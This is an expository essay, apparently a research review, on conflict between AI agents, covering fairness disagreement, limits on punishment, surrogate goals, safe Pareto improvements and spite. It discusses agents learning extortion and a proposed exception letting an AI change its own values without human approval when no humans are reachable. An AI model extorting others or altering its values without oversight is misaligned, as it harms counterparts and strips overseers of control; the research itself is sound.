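Clifton and Riché left open which welfare function to use, and hoped that the people deploying the agents would agree on one beforehand. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what happens when they don't agree. Suppose A and B must choose the same schedule for their plant or get nothing. The payoffs below, with A's first, come from Stastny and colleagues.

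| | B chooses the day schedule | B chooses the night schedule |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses the day schedule** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses the night schedule** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The day schedule gives the higher total, 5 instead of 4. The night schedule is more equal and better for whoever is worse off. Tossing a coin between them would give A an average of 3 and B 1.5, which maximises the product of their payoffs, another standard proposed by economists. Each choice has a reasonable principle behind it. But if A's developer trained it to maximise the total and B's developer trained it to favour equality, each agent will insist on its own schedule and both will get nothing.

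In this simple game, the agents fail to coordinate but don't treat each other as cheats. Punishment does occur in a version of the Coin Game that Stastny and colleagues designed. The players can collect some coins only together, and these benefit one player more than the other. Each player can also collect certain coins alone. The players maximise their combined payoff by taking only the shared coins. Under a standard that penalises inequality, the player who gains less may sometimes take a coin alone to catch up. An agent trained to maximise the combined payoff classified some of this catching up as defection and punished it.

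Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which lets an agent follow more than one standard of fairness. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent checks whether the behaviour fits another standard on its list. If it does, the agent picks a standard from the list again, at random in the simplest version, and keeps cooperating. It punishes only behaviour that fits no standard on the list.

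The next table shows how well pairs of agents did in the modified Coin Game. A score of 0 means complete failure, and 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the two standards.

| | Second agent maximises the total | Second agent penalises inequality | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent maximises the total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent penalises inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
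| **First agent accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing scored 0.12. Making the second agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first one flexible raised it to 0.91. When the agents swapped standards, they scored 0.92, presumably because only the player who gains less from the shared coins has a reason to take extra ones. A developer who tested only the swapped arrangement would have missed the problem.

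These agents knew each other's rewards and chose from a list of two fairness standards that the researchers had written. Agents in a real negotiation would have to guess what their partners want, and a partner's idea of fairness might not be on the list.

### The price of flexibility

Flexible agents are easier to exploit. If A accepts either schedule and B accepts only the night schedule, they will settle on the night schedule and A will get 2 instead of 4. If we assume that two flexible agents would end up on each schedule equally often, and ignore the time they spend finding a match, the owners of A and B face the following choice.

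| | B accepts only the night schedule | B accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts only the day schedule** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

The owners' choice of agent is a game of Chicken. Each would rather deploy a stubborn agent if the other's is flexible, and a flexible one if the other's is stubborn. If each expects the other to deploy a flexible agent, both deploy stubborn ones and get nothing. Flexibility therefore moves the problem of incompatible demands from the agents to their owners.

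Stastny and colleagues also showed that cleverer design can't eliminate the trade-off. Suppose A's strategy is built around the day schedule, B's is built around the night schedule, and neither is exploitable. Then A can't average more than 2 against B, because otherwise A would gain by deviating from the night schedule, which would make B's strategy exploitable. By the same reasoning, B can't average more than 1. A coordination device might let the agents reach these limits, but their total would still be only 3, compared with 4 or 5 if they agreed on a schedule.

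Punishment can make the outcome much worse. Stastny and colleagues proved that in some repeated games, two agents can each follow a strategy that is ideal by its own standard and yet punish each other forever, because each regards the other as the one that broke the rules.

### What a ban on coercive skill would remove

Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperative and coercive skill may be hard to train separately. Learning tit-for-tat is a partial exception, because its punishment policy is a separate network that a developer could delete. A screen that rejected every gain in coercive ability would require deleting it.

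The remaining agent would cooperate with everyone, including the exploiter, which would no longer need to hide its cheating. Norm-adaptive agents could still switch between standards of fairness, but they would have no way to respond to a partner that followed none of them. CLR's own researchers wrote or co-wrote both papers, so the screen would also have excluded their work.

However, keeping the punishment policy has a serious drawback, because the agent has learned how to leave another player as badly off as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this only means overdrawing, but in a more complex environment it could mean finding the loss that would hurt the target most. An extortionist could reuse the policy by changing only its trigger, so that the agent punishes B for refusing to hand over 15 units of electricity instead of for overdrawing. Shaping agents have already learned to extort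 their partners without being given a ready-made way to harm them.

A screen could instead allow punishment within limits on how severe it is, what triggers it and whether its effects can be undone.

### Severity

A punishment only has to outweigh what the cheat expects to gain. Overdrawing for a day earns A an extra 0.5, so a penalty slightly above 0.5 is enough if B always catches A. If B catches A only one time in four, the penalty must exceed 2. Better detection therefore allows milder punishment, so improving monitoring is safer than making penalties more powerful.

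Very weak penalties don't work. In the simulations in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over the population when the language model set the penalties itself. The population moved towards cooperation when the researchers set higher penalties.

A developer can also limit severity by changing what the agent learns to do. In an older algorithm, the agent punished defectors by playing selfishly for a while. Stastny and colleagues replaced the selfish play with a policy that minimised the opponent's reward. Going back to selfish play would still give the agent a way to respond to defectors, but wouldn't train it specifically to cause harm. This is probably the most useful of the severity limits, because it restricts the agent's skill as well as its behaviour. However, the agent might fail to deter an opponent that doesn't need its cooperation.

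Rewards can sometimes replace penalties altogether. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven language-model agents contribute to a shared fund. Agents that joined an institution with sanctions could spend one token either to take three from another member or to give that member one. A punishment therefore destroyed four tokens in total, while a reward destroyed none. Every model tested used more rewards than punishments, whereas people in an earlier experiment used more punishments.

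The GPT-4o agents almost never punished anyone and earned an average of 48 tokens a round, out of a possible 52. Agents running o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting punished nearly as often as they rewarded, and earned 37, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. This comparison can't show that punishment caused the losses, since groups with more free riders have more to punish, and the o3-mini result comes from a single run. Developers have also replaced all these models. But a welfare test should count what sanctions destroy as well as the contributions they encourage.

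### Trigger

The most important limit is on what triggers punishment, because it separates enforcing an agreement from extortion. It is also the hardest limit to specify, since an extortionist can call any refusal a defection. A developer could allow punishment only when the other party breaks terms it had accepted, but this wouldn't help if it had accepted them under threat. If there is no agreement, the norm-adaptive check is a reasonable substitute, because it stops an agent from punishing a partner that is following another recognised standard of fairness.

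Even a sensible trigger can become harmful when circumstances change. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) used an automated search to find rules for six language-model agents that could contribute tokens to a shared pool. The pool multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided the total equally. The search produced rules telling agents to contribute all ten tokens and punish those who didn't. These rules scored 0.47 on a measure combining productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.33 for groups without rules.

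The researchers then changed the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contribution destroyed value. The agents with the fixed rules kept contributing and punishing, because the rules tied punishment to a particular action rather than to the harm that action had once done to the group. They still scored 0.48, but groups with no rules now scored 0.51 and groups that wrote their own scored 0.54. In 30 runs across three environments, the groups that wrote their own rules never proposed that members pay to punish one another, although some proposed a 5% penalty for contributing too little.

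### Reversibility

Temporary punishment limits the damage from mistakes. Suppose A and B keep to their shares, but each has a 2% chance per day of wrongly concluding that the other has overdrawn. If punishment is permanent, their cooperation lasts about 25 days on average. If it lasts one day and the other side doesn't retaliate, false alarms reduce the pair's earnings by only about 2%. Learning tit-for-tat has both features.

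Some penalties, such as wrecking B's equipment, can't be undone even if they are brief, while suspending a trade for a day is easy to reverse. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight arrangements for a market in which 18 language-model agents traded goods and could cheat by taking a delivery without sending anything back. The arrangements included costly sanctions, contracts and reputation scores. The best was a mediator that carried out trades for the agents and could cancel them. Adding agents with instructions refined to disrupt the market reduced the honest agents' earnings by up to 13.3%, but trade continued. Preventing a cheat from gaining anything may therefore be better than punishing it afterwards, if the agents have a mediator they can trust.

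Designers can also start with mild penalties and increase them only for repeated offences. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) specifies penalties like these for agents that maintain a shared body of knowledge. No agent triggered the sanctions in any simulation, largely because a reputation system had already reduced misbehaving agents' influence. The paper notes that its case for sanctions is therefore speculative.

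These limits are a better basis for screening than a ban on every coercive gain, because they allow agents to defend themselves while excluding most of what an extortionist would want. But retraining can remove them, except where they restrict what the agent learns. The limits also don't settle disagreements about fairness. A and B could both obey strict limits on punishment and still penalise each other every day, each believing the other started it.

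## Surrogate goals and other safe Pareto improvements

Agents that disagree about what is fair may still agree that a destructive fight would be bad for both. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) build on this by leaving each side's demands unchanged but making it less damaging when those demands clash. DiGiovanni recommends SPIs partly because they should avoid both of CLR's backfire risks. CLR's researchers have chosen SPIs more explicitly for their ability to pass a screen than any other intervention.

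### Giving threats a harmless target

Oesterheld proposed the original idea in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2016, according to CLR's research list *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in 2017, and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggested adding a "meaningless" goal to an agent's existing ones as a honeypot for threats.

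Suppose B's owner fears that A will threaten to wreck B's equipment. The owner could make B's agent care about a worthless scrap transformer as much as it cares about the real equipment. If the scrap is slightly easier for A to wreck, A is better off threatening the scrap instead. B's agent gives in as often as it would to a threat against the equipment, but when it refuses, A destroys only scrap.

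B's agent has to respond to both threats in the same way. If it gave in less often to threats against the scrap, A would go back to threatening the equipment. If it gave in more often, A could extract more from B than before. DiGiovanni calls a policy "concession-equivalent" if the agent is just as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to a comparable threat against its real goals. The comparable threat is equally credible but would be slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. An agent can follow such a policy without acquiring a new goal.

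In an invented example, A demands 15 units of electricity from B, and B gives in three times out of four. When B refuses, A carries out its threat. If A wrecks the equipment, B loses 30 units and A loses 4. If A wrecks the scrap instead, A loses 3.9 and B's real goals are unaffected.

| Average per threat | Threat against the equipment | Threat against the scrap |
|---|---|---|
| B's loss from giving in | 11.25 | 11.25 |
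| B's loss from carried-out threats | 7.5 | 0 |
| A's cost of carrying out threats | 1 | 0.975 |
| A's net gain | 10.25 | 10.275 |

The surrogate goal saves B 7.5 units and A a little by preventing the damage that threats do when they fail. It passes both backfire checks because A demands the same 15 units and B hands them over equally often. But a surrogate goal does nothing about coercion that works, so B still loses as much to successful extortion as before.

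### How much cheaper the surrogate should be

A will switch to threatening the scrap only if it trusts B's agent to care about the scrap. If B's owner is bluffing, B will refuse every surrogate threat. Switching saves A so little that A would switch only if it put the chance of a bluff below about 0.2%. DiGiovanni suggests compensating threateners for this risk by making the surrogate threat much cheaper than the real one. If wrecking the scrap cost A nothing, A would tolerate almost a 9% chance of a bluff.

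The discount also makes threats more profitable. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this as a bargain in which the target pays the threatener an amount *R* to avoid the threat. If the threat would cost the target *T* and the threatener *C*, and *k* measures how credible it is, a standard bargaining theory predicts that the two will choose the *R* that maximises

(*kT* − *R*)(*kC* + *R*)

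which gives *R* = *k*(*T* − *C*)/2. For a fully credible threat with *T* at 30, the target pays 13 if *C* is 4 and 13.05 if *C* is 3.9. If the threat is free to carry out, the target pays 15. A tiny discount therefore hardly matters, but one large enough to overcome serious doubt would fail the check for exploitability.

Different threateners also have different costs, which the target may not know. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann) names this kind of private information as a key obstacle. Suppose one possible threatener could wreck B's equipment for 2 units and another for 6, and either could wreck the scrap for 3.9. The first will still threaten the equipment. The second can threaten the scrap instead, which cuts its cost by about a third and gives it more reason to make threats than before.

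### Simulated fights and renegotiation

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals in 2022 and introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement". In their framework, the owners delegate a game to representatives and can jointly agree to give them different payoffs to pursue. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use a broader definition. An SPI is a rule *f* that replaces the agents' strategies *p* with new strategies *f*(*p*), such that

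*U*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*)

for every agent *i* and every possible *p*, with some agent doing strictly better in at least one case. *U*ᵢ is agent *i*'s payoff.

The improvement is safe because it holds for every possible *p*. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives an example in which someone can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. Whether the $5 is an improvement depends on how they would have played, and they may each expect to win. An SPI leaves both at least as well off whichever of them is right, so they can accept it without first agreeing on who would win.

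Simulated conflict is another SPI open to A and B, using the trusted war simulator from Clifton's 2020 agenda. They bargain exactly as they would have otherwise, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated fight. The simulated fight is worth 60 units to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 for a real one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent, along with counting coup, a practice among Native American peoples of the Great Plains in which warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. He also plans to discuss how these cases differ from AI conflict.

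Simulated conflict is one kind of renegotiation. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining strategy and a proposal for what to do if that strategy leads to conflict. In DiGiovanni's example, two agents negotiate over what values to give a more powerful successor. One demands 50% of the influence over those values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. If both agents use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but when these clash, both propose that each side attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, which is a less destructive conflict.

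An agent that simply backs down whenever demands clash gives its rival a reason to demand more. DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”* how a renegotiation program can avoid this weakness. The program can offer its fallback only if the rival makes the same demands it would have made against the ordinary strategy inside the program, so a rival that demands more loses the fallback.

DiGiovanni uses "demand preservation" as a working term for the property these examples share. An SPI preserves demands when *d*(*f*(*p*)ᵢ) = *d*(*p*ᵢ) for every agent, where *d* is the demands a strategy makes. Nobody asks for more or settles for less, so such an SPI passes both backfire checks for any given set of original strategies.

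### When cheaper conflict raises demands

Agents may choose more aggressive strategies in the first place if they expect an SPI to soften the consequences. Suppose A could have 60 units for certain, or could demand 68, which B might refuse. If a refusal leads to a real fight, from which A expects only 50 units, demanding 68 is better on average only if the chance that B accepts is above 56%. If a refusal leads to a simulated fight worth 60 to A, demanding 68 is better on average if there is any chance that B accepts. When that chance is below 56%, A demands 68 only because the fight would be simulated, even though the simulation leaves the demand itself unchanged.

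B has good reason to refuse an SPI that makes A bolder. DiGiovanni offers two conditions that B might insist on:

- **Participation independence**: A demands what it would have demanded if B had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence**: A demands what it would have demanded if it had known, before setting its demand, that B would not take part.

If A fixes its demand in advance at 60% of the electricity, and so demands that much whether or not B takes part, it satisfies participation independence. But if A chose 60% because it expected B to take part, and would otherwise have demanded only 50%, it violates foreknowledge independence.

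Suppose B demands 45% and turns out not to use SPIs. They would reach a deal if A demanded 50%, but if A demands 60% because it is relying on the SPI, their demands total 105% and they have a real fight. Participation independence protects a B that joins, since joining leaves it in no worse a bargaining position than refusing. Foreknowledge independence also prevents fights with a B that never joins.

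DiGiovanni considers the argument for participation independence simple, but is less sure that foreknowledge independence is necessary. Foreknowledge independence would also be harder to check. Oesterheld points out that people who expect to use surrogate goals in 20 years could make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how they train their AI systems. A's owner might choose a tougher negotiator without consciously linking the choice to SPIs.

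Surrogate goals may handle this problem better than simulated fights if the agent adopts them early enough. An agent that already cares about the scrap transformer when it decides how hard to bargain has something to lose. If it sets its demands before it acquires the surrogate goal, and knows that later threats will target only scrap, it has little reason to be cautious.

### Keeping the stakes in proportion

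A simulated fight encourages higher demands because it makes fighting less damaging and leaves the other stakes unchanged. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) avoid this by using token games to change all the stakes in proportion. In a token game, each player privately writes down a token, the players reveal their tokens together, and they then take the real actions they committed in advance to take for that pair of tokens.

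One of their examples is a version of Chicken in which B can also concede, which gives A 8 and B 0. B would never normally concede, because swerving always gives it more. The table lists A's payoffs first.

| Moves by A and B | Ordinary payoffs | Token payoffs | What the tokens commit them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery between a crash and both swerving |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes and A pays B 3 |
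| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes and A pays B 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes and A pays B 4 |

Every token payoff is halfway between the ordinary payoff and 5. In the ordinary game, A does better to dare if it thinks the chance that B will dare is below one in six. The threshold is the same in the token game, so A has no new reason to be aggressive. If the players had only raised the crash payoff to −2, A would have done better to dare whenever it put that chance below two in five.

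Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that agents treat two games alike if the games have the same strategic structure. This is reasonable for players already committed to a game of Chicken. But the token game has higher payoffs, so it may attract players who would have stayed out of the ordinary one. Crashes can also still happen under the agreement. If both players choose the "dare" token, the lottery must produce a real crash five times in 12 to give each player an average payoff of −2.

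Such agreements are easier to find when the players can pay each other. In experiments on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's additions to earlier methods, especially payments, substantially increased how often a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) existed and how much it improved the outcome. In another version, the players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the tokens, like insurance. Under mild assumptions, an SPI then exists in almost every game where one side's gain isn't simply the other's loss.

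Token games also require less transparency than surrogate goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that anyone can see afterwards whether players acted as the tokens required, so a court or concern for reputation could enforce the agreement. To trust a surrogate goal, a threatener has to know a lot about how the agent makes decisions. In the paper's example, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each would lose 10 if both sent their navies, and a token game reduces that loss to 5.5 without any payments.

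### Why an agent might opt out

Agents still have to agree to use an SPI, and to use the same one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises a 2026 post on reasons to opt out. One is that agents have an incentive to demand more. Another is that an agent may refuse an SPI to signal that it is aggressive. For instance, a soft B has more to fear from a real fight than a tough B does, so a soft B might refuse a simulated one to avoid looking weak.

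Agents may also insist on different SPIs. Suppose A and B could settle their dispute with a simulated fight or by drawing lots. The simulated fight is worth 60 units to A and 40 to B. Drawing lots gives A a 55% chance of winning, so it is worth 55 to A and 45 to B. Both prefer either method to a real fight, but if A accepts only the simulation and B accepts only drawing lots, they fight for real. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem. It recreates the original bargaining problem, although the agents now have less to disagree about.

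Finally, an agent A that offers SPIs may worry that a rival B who knows this could refuse to use them and bargain harder, hoping that A has grown used to less harmful conflict. Participation independence doesn't solve this, since it restrains only the agents that adopt it.

Some people suspect that an agent would commit to ignoring every SPI offer so that it never has to react to a rival's move. In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni finds this unconvincing unless someone can explain how learning about the offer would make the agent worse off. He accepts that an agent may have reason not to look at a rival's demands, because looking can prompt the rival to demand more. But it doesn't follow that the agent would gain by ignoring an offer that only improves the outcome when bargaining fails.

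### When agents would choose to renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues looked for conditions under which each agent would choose to renegotiate for its own benefit. They studied games between programs that can read each other's code. In their main example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time.

| | B chooses slot 1 | B chooses slot 2 | B chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
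| **A chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each assistant is confident enough that the other will give way, A insists on slot 1, B insists on slot 2, and the meeting never happens. DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs respond to such failures as follows:

1. Each program works out what the two ordinary strategies would do against each other.
2. If the result is inefficient, so that one side could gain without the other losing, each program announces a set of fallback outcomes that it would accept. The set can depend on the other program's set.
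3. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. If they don't, both programs return to their ordinary strategies.

They first proved that, under their assumptions, an agent never expects to lose by putting its ordinary strategy inside some renegotiation program. Their main theorem is that each agent can safely accept fallbacks that give the other side as much as that side would get in its least favourite efficient outcome, but no more. For B, that outcome is slot 1, which gives it 1, so A can accept slot 1 or slot 3 as a fallback. By the same reasoning, B can accept slot 2 or slot 3, so they meet in slot 3 and get 1 each instead of nothing.

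A can accept slot 3 without encouraging B to be stubborn, because B could get the same payoff by giving in to A completely. Offering B anything better would give it a reason to provoke a clash. If every agent accepts these limited fallbacks, none does worse than in its least favourite efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that their assumptions don't guarantee anything better.

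This guarantee is most useful against conflicts that are worse than surrender. In the electricity dispute, A's least favourite efficient outcome gives every unit to B. A can expect 50 units from a fight, so a guarantee of at least 0 doesn't help it. But if A threatens to do 30 units of damage unless B hands over 15, the guarantee limits B's loss to 15. *Update for readers*, a summary of the theorem last revised in July 2026, gives the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the theorem implies they will avoid annihilation.

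The theorem requires agents to know each other's payoffs, commit independently, and verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. It also assumes that an agent renegotiates if it expects to do equally well either way. Unpublished CLR work suggests that agents may not need to commit independently, but DiGiovanni says his team still has to check this more precisely.

The most debatable assumptions concern beliefs. Each agent must be certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this by arguing that punishment would be pointless. If A offers a fallback only on the condition that B doesn't bargain harder against agents that use SPIs, B loses the fallback by doing so. But B might not examine A's program that closely, and might instead rely on a crude rule, such as demanding more from any agent known to use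 SPIs. *Update for readers* calls the assumptions arguably strong.

### A flaw in the proposed fallback

The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden found a more specific problem. The theorem's programs offer their fallback to any program that renegotiates, no matter how much it demands. Suppose A accepts only slot 1, and B's program would have accepted slot 1 as a fallback, giving A 3 and B 1. If A now also offers slot 3 to any renegotiating program, B can refuse slot 1 and still get 1. B loses nothing by refusing and might get slot 2 from a more flexible opponent, but its refusal reduces A's payoff from 3 to 1.

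This undermines the theorem's assumption that accepting more fallbacks won't make others less accommodating. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the current version invites exploitation. The likely fix is for A to offer slot 3 only if the offer hasn't made B less accommodating. DiGiovanni thinks this fix looks straightforward but still needs a formal check, and *Update for readers* is less confident that it will work. The theorem is a promising argument, but it won't be a secure guarantee until someone proves a corrected version.

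### The justification gap

Oesterheld has identified what he calls a gap in the justification for surrogate goals and SPIs in general. In his framework with Conitzer, an SPI leaves everyone at least as well off as if their representatives had played the original game, but this doesn't prove that it is better than the owners' other options. For example, instead of giving its agent a surrogate goal, B's owner could instruct it never to give in to threats. If A knew about this instruction in time, it would have no reason to threaten B, and B would lose nothing, compared with an average loss of 11.25 units with the surrogate goal.

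DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by allowing any strategy inside a renegotiation program. B's owner can choose a strategy of refusing all threats, then add a fallback in case A threatens B anyway. Their theorem addresses whether the fallback improves that strategy.

Oesterheld has considered a different solution, in which owners adopt surrogate goals first and only then decide whether to make other commitments. This works only if the two decisions are really separate. If an owner adopts a surrogate goal already planning to be more aggressive afterward, deciding in this order doesn't help.

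### Would AIs use SPIs anyway?

DiGiovanni expects that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophic conflict will probably use SPIs without help. He is more worried that early AIs or their developers will remove the option by accident, for example by making a hasty commitment that rules out renegotiation. CLR therefore focuses on preserving the option, partly through narrow tests of whether models make clear mistakes about SPIs.

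A sensible safety rule could also stop an AI from adopting a surrogate goal to make later threats less harmful. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then kill everyone who could approve a change. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. That depends on whether the AI can tell a surrogate goal from a more dangerous change when nobody could correct its mistake.

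### Do SPIs pass the tests?

If the agents' original strategies are fixed, SPIs need only demand preservation to pass the backfire checks. If agents choose those strategies knowing that SPIs exist, they must also satisfy participation independence, and probably foreknowledge independence if some of their rivals don't use SPIs. Agents have little reason to violate these conditions under proportional token games or surrogate goals with a small discount, but much more reason under simulated fights.

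The invented surrogate goal passes the welfare test by a comfortable margin. It reduces B's average loss per threat from 18.75 units to 11.25, so A would have to make two-thirds more threats before B was worse off. A gains only 0.025 units more from each threat, which makes such an increase unlikely. The margin would be smaller with a larger discount, or if the surrogate goal made A demand more.

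The cooperative-bias test raises a more serious concern, because most SPIs rely on strong commitment abilities that could also serve extortion. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, considers AIs that can make credible commitments that humans cannot. If such AIs are coming anyway, SPIs give them a less destructive way to use that ability. A developer that built the ability in order to make SPIs possible would have to count the extra extortion against SPIs. The developer would do better to begin with token games that a court can enforce, since these don't require an agent that can make all its threats credible.

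## Reducing spite and other conflict-prone preferences

Safe Pareto improvements make failed bargaining less destructive, so they don't appeal to an agent that wants the destruction. CLR's researchers have also looked for ways to keep AIs from acquiring such preferences. This approach seems to avoid the dual-use problem because it gives an AI no new skills.

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) define spite as wanting to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. A spiteful agent may want to harm everyone, or only members of some group. The paper calls a spiteful agent vengeful if it wants to harm those it thinks have wronged it. Macé et al. worry that spiteful AIs would fight more readily and might cause suffering even when no bargain is at stake.

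### How spite narrows the range of settlements

A simple way to model spite is to subtract part of the other side's payoff. If company B's agent is spiteful towards company A, it maximises

*U*_B = *x*_B − *s* × *x*_A

where *x*_A and *x*_B are the units of electricity each side ends up with, after any losses from fighting, and *s* is the weight of B's spite. In the electricity dispute, a fight gives A 50 units and B 30 on average, so B values it at 30 − 50*s*. B values a peaceful split that gives A *x* units at 100 − *x* − *sx*. It therefore prefers the split to a fight only if

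*x* < (70 + 50*s*)/(1 + *s*)

A still needs more than 50 units, so the range of deals that both prefer to fighting is 20/(1 + *s*) units wide. If A is equally spiteful, A also demands more before settling, and the range shrinks to 20(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*) units.

| Weight of spite (*s*) | Most that B will let A have | Range if only B is spiteful | Range if both are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
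| 0.25 | 66 | 16 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 63.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 0 |

When both weights are 1, each agent cares only about the gap between them. A fight leaves A 20 units ahead, as does a 60–40 split, so neither agent has a reason to prefer the split, even though the fight destroys 20 units. Even milder spite in B can lead to a fight if A doesn't know about it. For example, if B's weight is 0.5, B will refuse a demand for 65 units that a selfish B would accept.

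A taste for risk can narrow the range of possible deals even faster. A ends up with 90 units if it wins the fight and loses 10 if it doesn't. Suppose A values ending up with *x* units at (*x* + 10)², so that large wins count for much more than moderate ones. A then values the fight as much as a guaranteed 67.5 units, and the range is only 2.5 units wide. Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a rival forever than accept anything but their preferred settlement. Two such agents behave as though they had committed to incompatible demands, although neither chose to.

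### How training could produce spite

Training can produce spite directly by rewarding agents for beating each other. If an agent's reward is its own score minus its opponent's, the reward is the formula above with a weight of 1. The agent then gains reward by harming its opponent, even if the opponent never reacts.

Spite can also benefit an agent because of how others react to it. Evolutionary game theorists study this with models in which agents act on their own preferences, and selection favours whichever preferences bring the highest material payoff. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, uses a standard game of this kind. In one version, companies A and B sell electricity in the same market. The price is 10 minus the total amount they sell, and each company earns the amount it sells times the price. The table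 shows what they earn when a spiteful agent has a weight of one third, with A's earnings listed first.

| | B is selfish | B is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **A is selfish** | 11.1, 11.1 | 9, 12 |
| **A is spiteful** | 12, 9 | 9.4, 9.4 |

If B can see that A is spiteful, it expects A to flood the market and cuts its own sales to keep the price up. A sells 4 units and B sells 3, so A earns more. Each company earns more with a spiteful agent whatever the other does, but both earn less if both have one than if neither does.

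This explanation depends on agents seeing each other's preferences. Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, finds that spite is stable in many versions of such a game, but that only selfish preferences are stable when agents lack this information. Bargaining models give similar results. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, show that a tough bargainer may benefit when an opponent observes this toughness and adjusts to it. Under a broad class of bargaining rules, the populations in their model end up moderately tough. In Little and Zeitzoff's *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017), irrational toughness leads to better bargains but also more conflict.

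DiGiovanni and colleagues found a gap in the evolutionary argument. B could commit to selling 3⅓ units regardless of A's preferences. A would then earn 10.8 by acting spitefully and 11.1 by acting selfishly. Once the model allows such commitments, spite is no longer the only stable outcome. If working out a best response also takes any effort, a fixed selfish action wins in a single game.

However, an agent that needs a separate rule for each of many games may do worse than one that applies a single preference to all of them. The researchers simulated populations of ten agents playing two games, one where players strongly harmed each other and one where they slightly helped each other. Spite reached nearly its full strength once the harmful game made up about a tenth of play. The researchers had set the penalty for extra rules just high enough for a single preference to win, so the simulations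 show that this can happen but not that it is likely. They suggest that reinforcement learning could have similar effects, since it often favours simple strategies.

AIs could also learn spite from people. Clifton warns that an AI may copy biases that make people more aggressive than they would want to be on reflection. For instance, negotiators often overestimate how far their interests clash, and an AI that imitates them may treat every gain for the other side as a loss. Macé and colleagues add that training may fail to correct excessive vengeance. If agents learn to cooperate under the threat of permanent retaliation, nobody cheats, so the retaliation never happens and training never penalises it for being too harsh.

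### Removing the pressure towards spite

Most of the remedies that Macé and colleagues propose target these sources. Developers could:

- score agents on their own results instead of their rank;
- replace zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills;
- remove games like Chicken, in which a reputation for aggression makes others back down;
- filter vengeful behaviour out of human data, or tell the people who provide demonstrations how to act in disputes.

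They could also reward agents for benefiting others, or search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it there.

Developers won't adopt these changes unless their agents stay competitive. Zero-sum games may teach valuable skills, and some safety schemes rely on them. In debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge. The problem is harder in the electricity market, where a company that removes its agent's spite earns less whether its rival's agent is selfish or spiteful, so it has little reason to act alone.

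Removing only some of the harmful games may not reduce spite much either. If training works like the simulations, cutting these games from half of training to a tenth would have little effect. But the simulations also produced strong altruism when a small share of games let players greatly benefit each other. Adding a few such games might therefore do more than removing many harmful ones.

Macé and colleagues chose to work on preferences partly because agents tend to preserve them. A developer who fails to give an AI the right goals overall might still keep it from being spiteful, and that benefit could last. They weren't confident that this was possible, but thought some remedies might take little enough effort to justify further work.

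### Would a less spiteful agent be easier to exploit?

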